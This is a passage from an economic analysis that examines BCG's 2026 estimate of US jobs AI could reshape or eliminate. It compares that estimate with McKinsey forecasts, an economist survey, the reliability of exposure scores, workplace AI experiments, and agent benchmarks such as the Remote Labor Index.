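US employers end far more jobs than that every year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) counts 21.2 million layoffs and discharges in 2025. Webindia123's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026) puts the latest monthly figure, for October 2026, at 1.6 million, a rate of about 19 million a year. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) describes that monthly rate, 1% of employees, as near historic lows. If every job in BCG's estimate ended in a layoff, there would be one such layoff for every six ordinary ones at the low end of the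 estimate and one for every three at the high end.

Losses on that scale could be hard to see in the national total. BCG's low estimate works out at 275,000 jobs a month. According to Webindia123, monthly layoffs fell by 324,000 between October 2025 and October 2026, so an ordinary change in the economy was larger than the low estimate. The high estimate, about 516,000 a month, would be easier to see.

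But the comparison makes BCG's losses look milder than they are. The Bureau of Labor Statistics figure includes people fired for cause and seasonal workers whose contracts end, and employers refill many of those positions, whereas BCG counts only positions that disappear. Net job growth is a better comparison. Employers have added about 86,000 jobs a month in 2026, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026), or roughly a million a year. BCG's gross losses would be three to six times as large. If they were added to current trends, with no new jobs to offset them, employment would shrink by millions a year.

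Employers could also eliminate the positions without laying many people off. Americans quit 38 million jobs in 2025, so leaving between one in twelve and one in six of those vacancies unfilled would be enough. The cuts would be concentrated in a quarter of the workforce, but even there employers could make much of the reduction by not replacing people who leave. For example, a call centre with 100 representatives that had to cut 60 positions over five years would need to cut 12 a year. At the national quit rate of about 2% a month, about 24 people would leave in the first year anyway. The people most affected would then be those who would otherwise have been hired, and layoff counts don't include them.

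### Two dates in one subtraction

BCG expects the reshaping within two to three years and the job losses within four to five, but it subtracts all of the losses when it calculates the reshaped share. In 2028 most of the vulnerable jobs should still exist, and the people in them will presumably be working with the AI that later replaces them. If AI had eliminated no jobs by then, the reshaped share would be 66%. If the losses were spread evenly over five years, half would have happened after two and a half years, and the reshaped share would be about 59% to 61%.

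BCG can defend the subtraction by pointing to its own wording. Emerson and colleagues call the 10% to 15% a "point-in-time estimate" and write that their results reflect "potential exposure under current AI capabilities". On this reading, both figures describe a single end state in which companies have fully installed the AI of early 2026. The subtraction is then correct, because by then a job has either gone or remains in a changed form.

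This answers the objection to the arithmetic but undermines the dates, because BCG's model doesn't estimate how quickly companies will reach that end state. The formula for reshaped jobs includes every job above the 25% cutoff, so the headline can come true by 2029 only if nearly all employers of people in those jobs have brought AI into that work by then. If employers of 70% of those people had done so, AI would have affected about 46% of US jobs, even counting any it had eliminated.

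BCG gives reasons to doubt such fast adoption. Emerson and colleagues expect a "multiyear lag" between automation potential and its effect on the labour market, and they find that most industries still use AI at scale far less than they could. For 2028 or 2029, the subtraction makes the reshaped figure too low, while the assumption of complete adoption makes it too high. The overestimate is probably larger, since a lag of several years could easily mean that a third of employers have not adopted AI by then.

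### From hours to jobs

The formula converts working time directly into jobs. If AI can do 60% of the work in a substituted role, BCG counts 60% of the positions as vulnerable. This conversion works best where an employer has many people doing the same job. The invented warranty coordinator from earlier spends 26 of 40 hours on automatable tasks. A manufacturer with 20 coordinators would have 280 hours of work left each week, enough for seven full-time people, so it could remove 13 positions, or 65%. A manufacturer with one coordinator would have 14 hours left, too few for a full-time job. It could make the job part-time, add other duties or leave it unchanged.

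The conversion also assumes that AI saves all the time it could. If a worker spends 15 minutes checking each hour of work that AI takes over, the saving falls by a quarter. With *a* at 0.6, the vulnerable share would drop from 10.8–14.4% to 8.1–10.8%. The formula also leaves out the price of the software, so a job counts as vulnerable even if the software would cost more than the worker's salary.

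Some sociologists reject this way of counting. casilli.fr's *Young Workers Haven't Been Replaced by AI* argues that a job is more than the sum of its tasks and that economists keep overlooking this. For example, the coordinator in a small office may remember which supplier shipped faulty pumps last winter, even though that isn't on any list of tasks.

The formula could also undercount eliminated jobs. An employer that automates 65% of a role may give the remaining tasks to another department and abolish the role. This seems most likely where the remaining tasks resemble work that someone else already does. Without evidence on how often employers merge roles, the formula's estimate could be too high or too low, although the time spent checking AI's work and the cost of installing it both suggest that it is too high.

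Describing the result as a measure of potential only partly supports BCG's statement that 10% to 15% of jobs "could be eliminated." The figure makes good sense as the amount of work, expressed in full-time jobs, that AI could take over without customers buying enough extra to make up for it. For that many jobs to be eliminated, employers would also have to be able to combine those hours into whole positions.

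### The demand adjustment

In the formula, a higher demand adjustment produces more vulnerable jobs. At 1, a divergent role loses as many jobs as a substituted role with the same automation potential, and at 0.5 it loses half as many. However, Emerson and colleagues describe the adjustment as "reflecting how much employment persists as output grows", which would naturally mean that a higher number leaves more people employed.

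The simplest explanation is that BCG made a slip and meant how much of the job *loss* persists. But if BCG meant what it wrote and multiplied the losses by 1 − *k*, the part that doesn't persist, the vulnerable share would be 12*a* + 12*a*(1 − *k*). With *a* at 0.83, this gives 10% to 15%, a closer match than the literal formula can produce.

The literal reading of the formula is still more likely, because BCG says it multiplies by the adjustment, and an average automation potential of 83% seems very high for a group that includes insurance agents. But the published figures don't show which reading is correct. The national headline would be the same either way, while substituted roles such as call centre representatives would lose about 60% of their jobs on the literal reading and about 83% on the other.

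On the literal reading, the adjustment never falls below 0.5, so demand can save at most half of the jobs that AI would otherwise eliminate. Every divergent role must then lose at least a fifth of its jobs, however strongly customers respond. BCG doesn't explain why it chose 0.5. Under the employment formula given earlier, if AI removes 60% of the labour per unit, labour is 60% of the cost and customers get all the savings, an adjustment of 0.5 corresponds to a price elasticity of demand of about 1.25. At an elasticity of 2, employment would fall by only about 2%, but BCG's floor would still give a loss of 30%.

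Even as a measure of potential at one point in time, BCG's estimate needs a defined formula. BCG could resolve the ambiguity by publishing one worked example.

### Jobs that the model doesn't count

BCG leaves new jobs out of its estimate, but Emerson and colleagues write that "new-job creation will happen rapidly", while full replacement will be slower. Their examples of new jobs include the scarce specialists who fit AI systems into companies' operations. If they are right about the timing, the gains would arrive before most of the losses, and a net estimate for the next few years could be quite different from the gross one.

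BCG's defence is strongest on the omission of new jobs, because a count of vulnerable jobs doesn't have to include them. It may also be wise not to guess, since nobody can reliably list occupations that don't exist yet.

Past experience suggests the omission is large. The BCG Henderson Institute points out that the US had 17 million more jobs a decade after a 2013 forecast that nearly half of US employment was "potentially automatable". That net gain is about equal to the low end of BCG's new estimate of gross job losses. BCG's *Why AI Will Not Lead to a World Without Work* explains that such gains could come about because AI lowers costs and prices, which lets people buy more with their incomes, and the extra spending creates work elsewhere.

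Most of the jobs needed to offset the losses would have to come from outside "amplified" roles, the ones BCG expects to benefit most directly. Amplified roles account for 5% of jobs, or about 8 million. If they grew by 20%, they would add 1.65 million jobs, a tenth of BCG's low estimate of losses, and they would have to triple to offset that estimate in full.

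## Other forecasts and the reliability of task scoring

Two other prominent forecasts of AI's effect on US employment came out in 2026, one from McKinsey and one from a large survey of economists and other forecasters. Their figures seem to conflict with BCG's, mostly because they count different things. BCG's figures depend on rating thousands of tasks by whether AI could do them, and researchers have found that two raters following the same instructions can reach very different totals.

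### McKinsey's forecast for 2035

The McKinsey Global Institute published its forecast on 29 September 2026. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that over the next decade automation could reduce demand for labour by the equivalent of about 36 million jobs, while economic growth, including in the AI industry, creates demand for more than 40 million. They expect the US to have more jobs in 2035 than today, and fewer workers to fill them because the population is ageing. About 11 million people, or 7% of current employees, might have to change occupations. The estimate ranges from 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast companies adopt automation and how much that reduces their need for workers.

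The 11 million is much smaller than the 36 million because much of the change happens within occupations. Suppose an occupation has a million jobs, and automation removes 300,000 of them while rising demand adds 200,000. All 300,000 count towards the 36 million, but only 100,000 people have to look for a different kind of work.

McKinsey's research focuses on where people go after losing a job, which BCG's model doesn't address. In *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces*, Catlin (2026) and fellow senior partner Eric Kutcher write that an average of 770,000 workers a year would have to move into a different field, 3.6 times the historical rate. According to *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says* (Gioino, 2026), about 788,000 a year made similar moves between 2019 and 2022, and McKinsey found no lasting damage. But the pandemic surge was brief,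 and McKinsey expects the coming one to last at least a decade.

Only one in seven of the workers who have to change occupations could do so with little retraining and no pay cut. An administrative assistant already does tasks that make up about 58% of a project manager's work, but many employers want project managers to have a degree and a professional certificate. A dishwasher has only about 20% of the skills that a home health aide needs. About 85% of growing jobs require a credential. The law requires one for 38% of growing jobs, and for the other 47% it is only an employer's preference, which should be easier to change.

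Ramírez and colleagues also expect more than 70% of workers to need "some level of reinvention", because new tasks may take up more than 15% of their time, or six hours of a 40-hour week. An outsider could check the 15% threshold in a workplace from a record of how people spend their time, but could not check BCG's "materially changes" that way.

### The survey of economists and forecasters

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and about 400 members of the public. The researchers work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took an average of eight hours to complete.

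Its main measure of employment is the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The rate was 62.6% in January 2025. The median economist expects it to be 61% at the start of 2030 and 58.3% at the start of 2050, largely continuing a decline that began two decades ago.

Karger and colleagues also asked for forecasts under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses all customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. They gave these estimates before March 2026, so the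 14% may already be out of date.

The median economist expects labour force participation to fall to 55% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, against 59.2% if it is slow. Karger and colleagues multiply the difference of 4.2 percentage points by the roughly 270 million Americans aged 16 and over to get 11 million fewer people in the labour force, which they round to 10 million jobs lost to AI. The same calculation for 2030 gives about 6 million, based on forecasts of 59.3% for rapid progress and 61.5% for slow. The economists' overall forecast for 2030 is only half a percentage point below their forecast for slow progress, or about 1.4 million people.

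That is a small fraction of the 17 to 25 million jobs that BCG thinks AI could eliminate around the same time. But a call centre representative who loses a job and looks for another is still in the labour force. An economist could accept BCG's estimate and still forecast 61% if they expected nearly everyone affected to find other work or keep looking.

The medians are also very uncertain. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' forecasts of labor force participation in 2050 under rapid progress, the middle 80% of the distribution ran from about 45% to 65%, or from a steep fall to a slight rise. Disagreement about long-run outcomes came mostly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different views of how fast AI would improve. BCG is therefore right to model substitution and demand separately from what AI can do, but experts also disagree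 most about these questions.

The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues adjusted for experience and region, but only two of the 69 came from their list of especially well-known economists.

### Differences of definition and real disagreements

| Forecast | What it counts | Figure | By when | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
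| Emerson and colleagues | Jobs that remain but change | 50–55% of jobs | 2028–2029 | AI of early 2026; no robots except self-driving vehicles |
| Emerson and colleagues | Jobs that AI could eliminate, not counting new ones | 10–15% (17–25 million) | 2030–2031, or later | Same |
| Ramírez and colleagues | Demand for labour that automation removes, in full-time jobs | 36 million | 2035 | AI and other automation, adopted at a middling pace |
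| Ramírez and colleagues | Workers who have to change occupation | 11 million (6–16 million) | 2035 | Includes growth in demand as well as losses |
| Ramírez and colleagues | Workers whose new tasks take over 15% of their time | Over 70% | 2035 | Includes people who stay in their occupation |
| Karger and colleagues | Adults working or looking for work (median economist) | 61%; about 59% with rapid AI progress | Start of 2030 | All causes, including ageing |
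| Karger and colleagues | Jobs lost to AI | About 10 million | 2050 | Rapid AI progress |

McKinsey's lower figure of 11 million is compatible with BCG's 17 to 25 million because the two count different things. BCG counts positions that disappear, while McKinsey counts people who can't find work in the same occupation after allowing for growth. McKinsey's 36 million is closer to what BCG measures, and equals about 22% of BCG's 165 million jobs. Spread over ten years, that is 3.6 million jobs a year, near the bottom of BCG's range of 3.3 to 6.2 million. The two firms therefore broadly agree on the annual rate of loss. McKinsey's estimate supports BCG's less than an independent one would, because McKinsey, like BCG, sells advice on redesigning work.

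Different definitions also explain at least part of the gap between two estimates of what AI could do now. BCG's average automation potential is 40%, while McKinsey's *Agents, robots, and us* estimates that existing technology could in theory automate about 57% of US work hours. McKinsey's figure includes robots, most of which BCG leaves out.

The firms disagree about timing. BCG expects AI to reshape more than half of jobs by 2028 or 2029, whereas McKinsey's figure of over 70% is for 2035. If new tasks grow at a steady pace to fill 20% of a job's week by 2035, they won't pass McKinsey's 15% threshold until about 2033. Many jobs could therefore meet McKinsey's definition in 2035 but show little change in 2028 or 2029.

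The forecasts also convert hours into jobs differently. Ramírez and colleagues assume that automating work does not reduce the demand for labour one for one. Automation could take over about 80% of working hours in office and administrative support by 2035, but Estrada (2026), in *McKinsey: Automation could absorb half of U.S. work hours by 2035*, points out that this doesn't mean 80% of the jobs will disappear. Under BCG's formula, automating 80% of the hours in a role classed as substituted would eliminate 80% of its jobs.

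Across the whole economy, though, BCG estimates fewer job losses relative to automation than McKinsey does. McKinsey expects automation to take over more than half of all working hours and remove about 22% of jobs, or at most 0.44 percentage points of jobs for each point of hours. BCG estimates that 10% to 15% of jobs will be lost, based on an average automation potential of 40%, which gives a ratio of 0.25 to 0.38. BCG's ratio is lower even though it assumes one-for-one losses in substituted roles, because it assumes no losses in roles where AI assists people or where the automation potential is below 40%.

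### From 47% to 9%

Forecasters had a similar argument in the 2010s. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. They rated whole occupations, so if they rated bookkeeping as high-risk, they counted every bookkeeper's job as high-risk. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn instead used the tasks that individual workers reported doing, and estimated 9%.

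Forecasts can differ greatly depending on whether they rate whole occupations or each person's work, as an invented example shows. Suppose a forecaster counts a job as at risk if at least 70% of the work is routine. Out of 100 bookkeepers, 30 do only routine work. The other 70 also deal with clients and colleagues, so only 64% of their work is routine. The average is about 75%, so a forecaster who rates the occupation counts all 100 jobs as at risk, while one who rates each person's work counts 30.

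BCG's method falls between these two. It scores tasks, as Arntz and colleagues did, but then gives everyone in a role the same automation potential and applies its cutoffs to the whole role. Using 1,500 narrow roles makes the work within each role more similar, but people in the same role still do some different tasks.

In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated how many jobs employers could automate over the next "decade or two", not how many they would. The later growth in total employment, which the BCG Henderson Institute cites as evidence against their forecast, therefore can't refute the 47% estimate or confirm the 9% one. A better test would be whether the occupations they rated riskiest shrank compared with others. Karger and colleagues describe the 2013 work as still the standard baseline for classifying occupations by their exposure to computerisation, so economists have kept using its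 ranking even though the 47% no longer looks like a prediction of job losses.

McKinsey has also revised its 2023 forecast, from 12 million people changing occupation by 2030 to 11 million by 2035. The new forecast implies about 1.1 million people a year, down from about 1.7 million, though Gioino calls the new total close to the old one.

### What exposure scores measure

Most research on jobs and AI now relies on exposure scores for occupations. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), the most cited ones come from *GPTs are GPTs*, an OpenAI-led paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. *GPTs are GPTs* counts a task as exposed if a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering the quality. Both people and a language model judged the tasks.

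In their preferred score, Eloundou and colleagues give a task one point if a chatbot alone could save that much time, and half a point if it would need additional software. An occupation with ten tasks, of which three earn a full point and four earn half a point, would score (3 + 4 × 0.5) / 10, or 50%. A person might still do part of each of those seven tasks, so a 50% score implies less automation than a 50% automation potential in BCG's model, where AI could do the tasks itself. The ratings are also based on the AI of early 2023.

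Other researchers have scored occupations differently. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans had members of the public rate how closely various uses of AI relate to human abilities, then combined the ratings for each occupation. As *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* explains, they rescaled the results so that the average across 774 occupations is zero. Such a score can rank occupations, but it can't show how much work AI could do, because the average would still be zero if AI became twice as capable at everything. Michael Webb compared job descriptions with the text of AI patents, using a 2020 definition of AI that predates chatbots.

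Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale in which many occupations rank differently on exposure to AI than on how much their workers use it. Several clerical occupations, for example, have high exposure but low use. Brookings adds that exposure measures also differ from one another, and that a study's results can depend on which one it uses.

Rai (2026) concludes in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* that the scores of Felten and of Eloundou largely relabel cognitive work. Across 773 occupations, the two scores have a correlation of 0.86 with each other, but they also correlate with how much thinking a job requires, at 0.85 and 0.70 respectively, and both fall steeply as manual work increases. Felten's score combines ratings for at least ten kinds of AI, yet a single factor accounts for about 88% of the variation in those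 ratings. Occupations with higher scores pay more, but among occupations with similar cognitive demands, those with higher scores pay less.

The scores could still be right, since language models do mostly cognitive work. But when researchers use them to explain changes in employment, as several payroll studies do, anything else that hurts office jobs can look like an effect of AI, such as higher interest rates or a correction after overhiring in the pandemic. Webb's patent score barely correlates with the other two scores and correlates only weakly with cognitive work, but Rai didn't test whether it measures AI's effect on jobs any better.

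This problem probably affects BCG's scores less. Physicians and teachers do highly cognitive work, but BCG places both below its 25% cutoff because its criteria exclude tasks that need emotional intelligence or complex judgment about people.

### When different AI models score the same tasks

Many researchers use AI models to score tasks. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three leading models the same tasks and the most common set of instructions. Average exposure was 3.6 times as high with one model as with another, and agreement between models was as low as 57%.

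Yin's own summary, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), gives a range of 14% to 51% for the share of occupations with high direct exposure. The upper figure is 3.6 times the lower, so these may instead be the lowest and highest averages. If so, BCG's average of 40% would fall within that range, though BCG used stricter criteria.

Yin and colleagues then tested whether the choice of model affects employment research. They compared changes in employment between more and less exposed workers, and between more and less exposed counties. For individual workers, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold depending on which model did the scoring. For counties, the estimate went from a statistically significant loss of jobs to a gain that was not statistically significant. Yin's summary overstates this as a reversal in which exposure "predicted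 employment gains". It is still a serious problem if the same method and employment data can show either job losses or no detectable effect.

The estimated effect changed sign, so the models must have differed in which counties their scores made look more exposed, as well as in how high they scored overall. If one model had only scored everything 3.6 times as high as another, the estimated effect per point of exposure would have been 3.6 times smaller, but still negative and significant.

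A later comparison, *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), is more reassuring. It uses three newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, to score nearly 18,000 pairs of tasks and occupations under the same instructions, which first rule out tasks that need physical work. Each model gave 43% to 44% of tasks a score of zero, and each model's scores correlated with Eloundou's at 0.91 to 0.92, but average exposure still depended on the model.

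But most of that agreement comes from separating physical work from desk work, which is easy to do. Among the tasks that passed the physical test, the correlation with Eloundou's scores was only 0.38 to 0.43. BCG has to make much finer distinctions, for example between a content marketer and a financial analyst, and the scores agree least on those.

Researchers have ways to reduce the problem. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) uses almost the same concept as BCG, a task's automation potential with current AI, but scores each task with eight models that differ in provider, size and release date. Agreement among them is stronger evidence than agreement among near-copies of one system. The study also rescores 93,000 tasks with earlier versions of two models to check how much the version affects the scores. Mouchel (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured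 from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, argues for giving the scoring model outside evidence of what AI can do, instead of relying on its unaided answers, and for repeating the scoring as AI improves.

### Ranking occupations

Defenders of exposure scores say that the scores can show which occupations AI is more likely to affect, even if they can't predict how many jobs will be lost. Yin likewise calls them useful indicators of where AI is advancing fastest. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* argues that they can help governments decide where to direct support until better data are available, although it calls them "conjecture" and not measurements. *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, reports consistent labour market findings across five measures of exposure.

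This is a reasonable defence for broad comparisons. A state with money to retrain either clerks or roofers can use almost any of these scores to decide which group AI is more likely to affect. The defence is weaker for comparisons among office jobs, because the scores correlate weakly there and the county estimates changed sign. Agreement among several measures is also weaker evidence if most of them capture the same cognitive work.

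Even if exposure scores are reliable, the occupations most exposed to AI won't necessarily lose the most jobs. Karger and colleagues found no relationship between Eloundou's exposure scores and the share of economists who expected each occupation to grow by 2030. The economists expected general and keyboard clerks to decline, and health professionals and personal care workers to grow. But growth also depends on population ageing, incomes and demand for the product, and BCG itself stresses the importance of demand.

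In any case, BCG can't rely on this defence for its headline figures, because its fixed cutoffs and its formula for job losses both need accurate scores, not just the correct ranking.

### How a different scorer would change BCG's figures

It is unknown whether BCG used an AI model to score its tasks. If it did, the findings of Yin and colleagues apply quite directly to BCG. If consultants scored the tasks, they may have agreed with one another more or less than the models did.

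The table gives a rough estimate of how BCG's results would change if another scorer had rated every role a quarter lower (30% instead of 40%, for example) or a quarter higher (50% instead of 40%). It keeps BCG's cutoffs and spreads jobs evenly within the segments, as in the earlier estimates of how much the cutoffs matter.

| Scores | Vulnerable | Reshaped |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter lower | 6–8% | 45–47% |
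| Reconstruction of BCG's | 11–14% | 52–55% |
| A quarter higher | 16–21% | 52–57% |

The estimate of job losses is the more sensitive of the two, because higher scores push more roles over the 40% line and also raise the losses in each role. If BCG moved that line along with the average, the effect would be smaller, with losses of 8% to 11% for the lower scores and 14% to 18% for the higher ones. Either way, the results extend well beyond BCG's published range of 10% to 15%. The highest scores in this example are only 1.7 times the lowest, whereas Yin and colleagues found a 3.6-fold gap.

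In Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Yin and colleagues recommend that any study with AI-generated scores report results from several models. BCG could do this without revealing anything about its clients, since the task descriptions are public.

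## Experiments, capability tests and usage logs

In BCG's model, a role with high automation potential loses jobs only if AI substitutes for the people in it, and BCG uses a description of the work to decide whether it does. Researchers have tested this more directly, first by giving AI to some workers and not to others, and more recently by having AI do whole projects alone.

### Support staff and consultants

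In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer support workers at a company that sells business software. In 2020 and 2021, the company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies, which workers could send, edit or ignore. Because the rollout was staged, the researchers could compare workers who had the assistant with those who didn't yet. Workers with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour on average. The increase was about 30% for the least skilled workers, while the most skilled worked slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

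That is augmentation in the occupation BCG uses as its main example of substitution. But if customers have the same number of problems as before, a 15% gain per hour means the company needs 13% fewer hours of support. The assistant was also built on a language model from before ChatGPT and couldn't close a case by itself, whereas BCG has in mind AI agents that can. The study is good evidence that AI can help new staff catch up, but not of how many of them a company needs once AI answers the first call.

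BCG consultants took part in the best-known experiment on AI in professional work. For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly gave some of 758 consultants access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. On 18 tasks about developing and launching a new shoe, the consultants with AI completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better. The researchers also designed a business case that GPT-4 would get wrong. Without AI, 84% of consultants solved it. Those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it, because many accepted a plausible wrong answer. GPT-4 is now obsolete, and a current model might well solve that case, but consultants still risk trusting AI on tasks it gets wrong.

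In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), a follow-up study at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it. For the person using the AI this is augmentation, but an employer could also conclude that one person can now do the work of two. The result is therefore consistent with both augmenting workers and replacing them, whereas BCG assigns each role to one or the other.

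### Software developers

Early trials of AI coding assistants found large gains for developers. In 2023, Peng and colleagues asked 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server, and those with an assistant finished in 56% less time. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined field experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Access to the assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

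METR, a research group that tests AI systems, got the opposite result in July 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for years, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Estimates that rely on asking people how much AI helps them may therefore be unreliable.

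METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers from the original group now took about 18% less time with AI, while new recruits took about 4% less. Both results are consistent with no effect. METR thinks both figures are probably too low, because many developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The experiment can't measure AI's benefit on those tasks, which are likely to be the ones where it helps most.

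More recent evidence comes from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed the company's employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. By August 2026, AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. The study isn't an experiment, and few companies resemble Anthropic, which also sells the tools. But the need for people to read and check AI output would slow the replacement of workers anywhere.

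These studies all measure what a person does with AI, so they could not have found that AI replaces workers. To learn whether AI can do the work without the person, researchers have to test it on its own.

### AI alone on freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI agents on real freelance work. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects by freelancers on the website Upwork. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, each project includes the client's brief, any files the freelancer received and the finished work. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the same brief and files. It succeeds if a majority of three human reviewers judge that its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's, so that a "reasonable client" would accept it.

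In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), citing Anthropic's figures, reports a best score of 41.3% by November 2026.

| Date | Best agent | Success rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | About 99 |

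Better models account for only part of the increase. Testers could at first spend up to $30 on each project, but by July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Agents could also work for up to 24 hours and use more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised each piece of work and sent it back for revision. Opus 4.6 would probably have scored above 4.2% under these conditions. But employers can buy the better setup along with the better model, so the whole increase matters for jobs.

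Fable 5.2 also scores well above other models. Hinchcliffe gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper Anthropic model, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score has doubled roughly every three months, but that can't continue for long, because one more doubling would take it to 83% and the maximum is 100%.

BCG's five criteria may count some tasks that AI can't do and leave out others that it can. BCG treats a task as automatable only if rules, precedents or procedures determine the outcome. But in 2025, Scale Labs found that agents did best on sound effects, logos, advertising images, reports and data retrieval, and no rule determines what makes a good logo. In July 2026, agents still failed at transcribing music, which has a much more definite right answer. The Center for AI Safety also found that agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer.

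### Code that a project would accept

FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, tests whether AI models can write patches (changes to a program's code) that are good enough to merge into real open-source projects. This is a higher standard than working code, because a patch can run correctly and still duplicate existing features or make the code harder for the next engineer to work on. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%.

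In April, Emerson and colleagues wrote that AI had "largely mastered the domain of coding", though not system design, security checks or integration. If AI had mastered coding by then, the best model seven months later should get more than half of its patches accepted. But a patch can also fail because of work that BCG assigns to people, such as making the code fit with the rest of the program. FrontierCode therefore tests part of what BCG called an open question, and AI now succeeds at that part about half the time. It doesn't test broader system design, because someone has already decided what each patch should do.

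At a slightly lower effort setting, which limits how much computing the model uses, Fable 5.2's patches cost an average of $6.72 per task. At the highest setting, the cost rose to $44.70 and the score was lower than at the setting below it, so a company can't make the patches more reliable just by paying more. An engineer's time costs so much more than $6.72 that the patches would be worth buying even if only half were usable, but someone has to read them all to find the usable ones. For now, this supports BCG's view that AI augments software engineers, although they are increasingly working as reviewers.

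### Whether AI has met BCG's condition

BCG said it would have to revisit its framework if AI could consistently do open-ended work requiring judgment, on its own and at a human level. The RLI comes close to testing this, because the agents work alone, their work is judged against a professional's, and many of the projects are open-ended. One client wanted a redesigned bathroom, and another wanted a one-minute advertisement that would build trust in a tree-care company.

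At its best, AI can already do things most professionals could not. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing. But BCG's condition requires AI to perform "consistently", and Fable 5.2 fails on nearly six in ten freelance projects, and half of its patches fail.

The research group Epoch AI found similar unevenness when it tested AI on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In February 2026, AI failed every task in a smaller trial by one Epoch researcher. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that by October the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. This score doesn't measure how much of the work was usable, since a chart that meets two thirds of its requirements may still be wrong. In *How good are Fable 5.2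 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

So AI had not met BCG's condition by November 2026, at least on an ordinary reading of "consistently". BCG doesn't say what success rate would be enough, and the condition is all or nothing, while employers can start replacing people well before AI is consistent. Suppose a small firm would pay a freelancer $200 for a project, and that an attempt by AI costs $70, including the time to check it. If the attempt fails, the firm hires the freelancer after all. With a success rate of *p*, the average cost is

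70 + 200(1 − *p*)

Trying AI first costs the firm less than $200 on average once the AI's success rate, *p*, exceeds 35%. At Fable 5's rate of 15.8%, the average would be $238, so the firm wouldn't try it. At 41.3%, the average falls to $187. The $70 cost of an attempt is invented, and a more expensive attempt or a tight deadline would raise the threshold. But under these assumptions, freelancers lose about two fifths of the projects at the 41.3% rate, even though the AI fails at most of them.

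### What this does to a forecast fixed in early 2026

BCG's model holds AI capability at its early 2026 level. The best published Remote Labor Index (RLI) score from that time is 4.2%, a tenth of the score in November 2026. The estimate was therefore out of date within eight months as a forecast of what will happen to jobs by 2031.

AI can complete ten times as many projects after only a moderate improvement on each step, without being able to do ten times as many tasks, because a project usually fails if any important step fails. Imagine a project with ten steps, each with the same independent chance of success. If that chance is 73%, AI completes about 4% of projects. At 92%, it completes over 40%. Further gains are harder, since completing 90% of projects would take a success rate of about 99% on each step. In early 2026 BCG put the average automation potential of US jobs at 40%, while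 agents completed only 4% of the freelance projects they were given. Both figures could be right, since automation potential is about tasks and a project requires many steps to succeed together.

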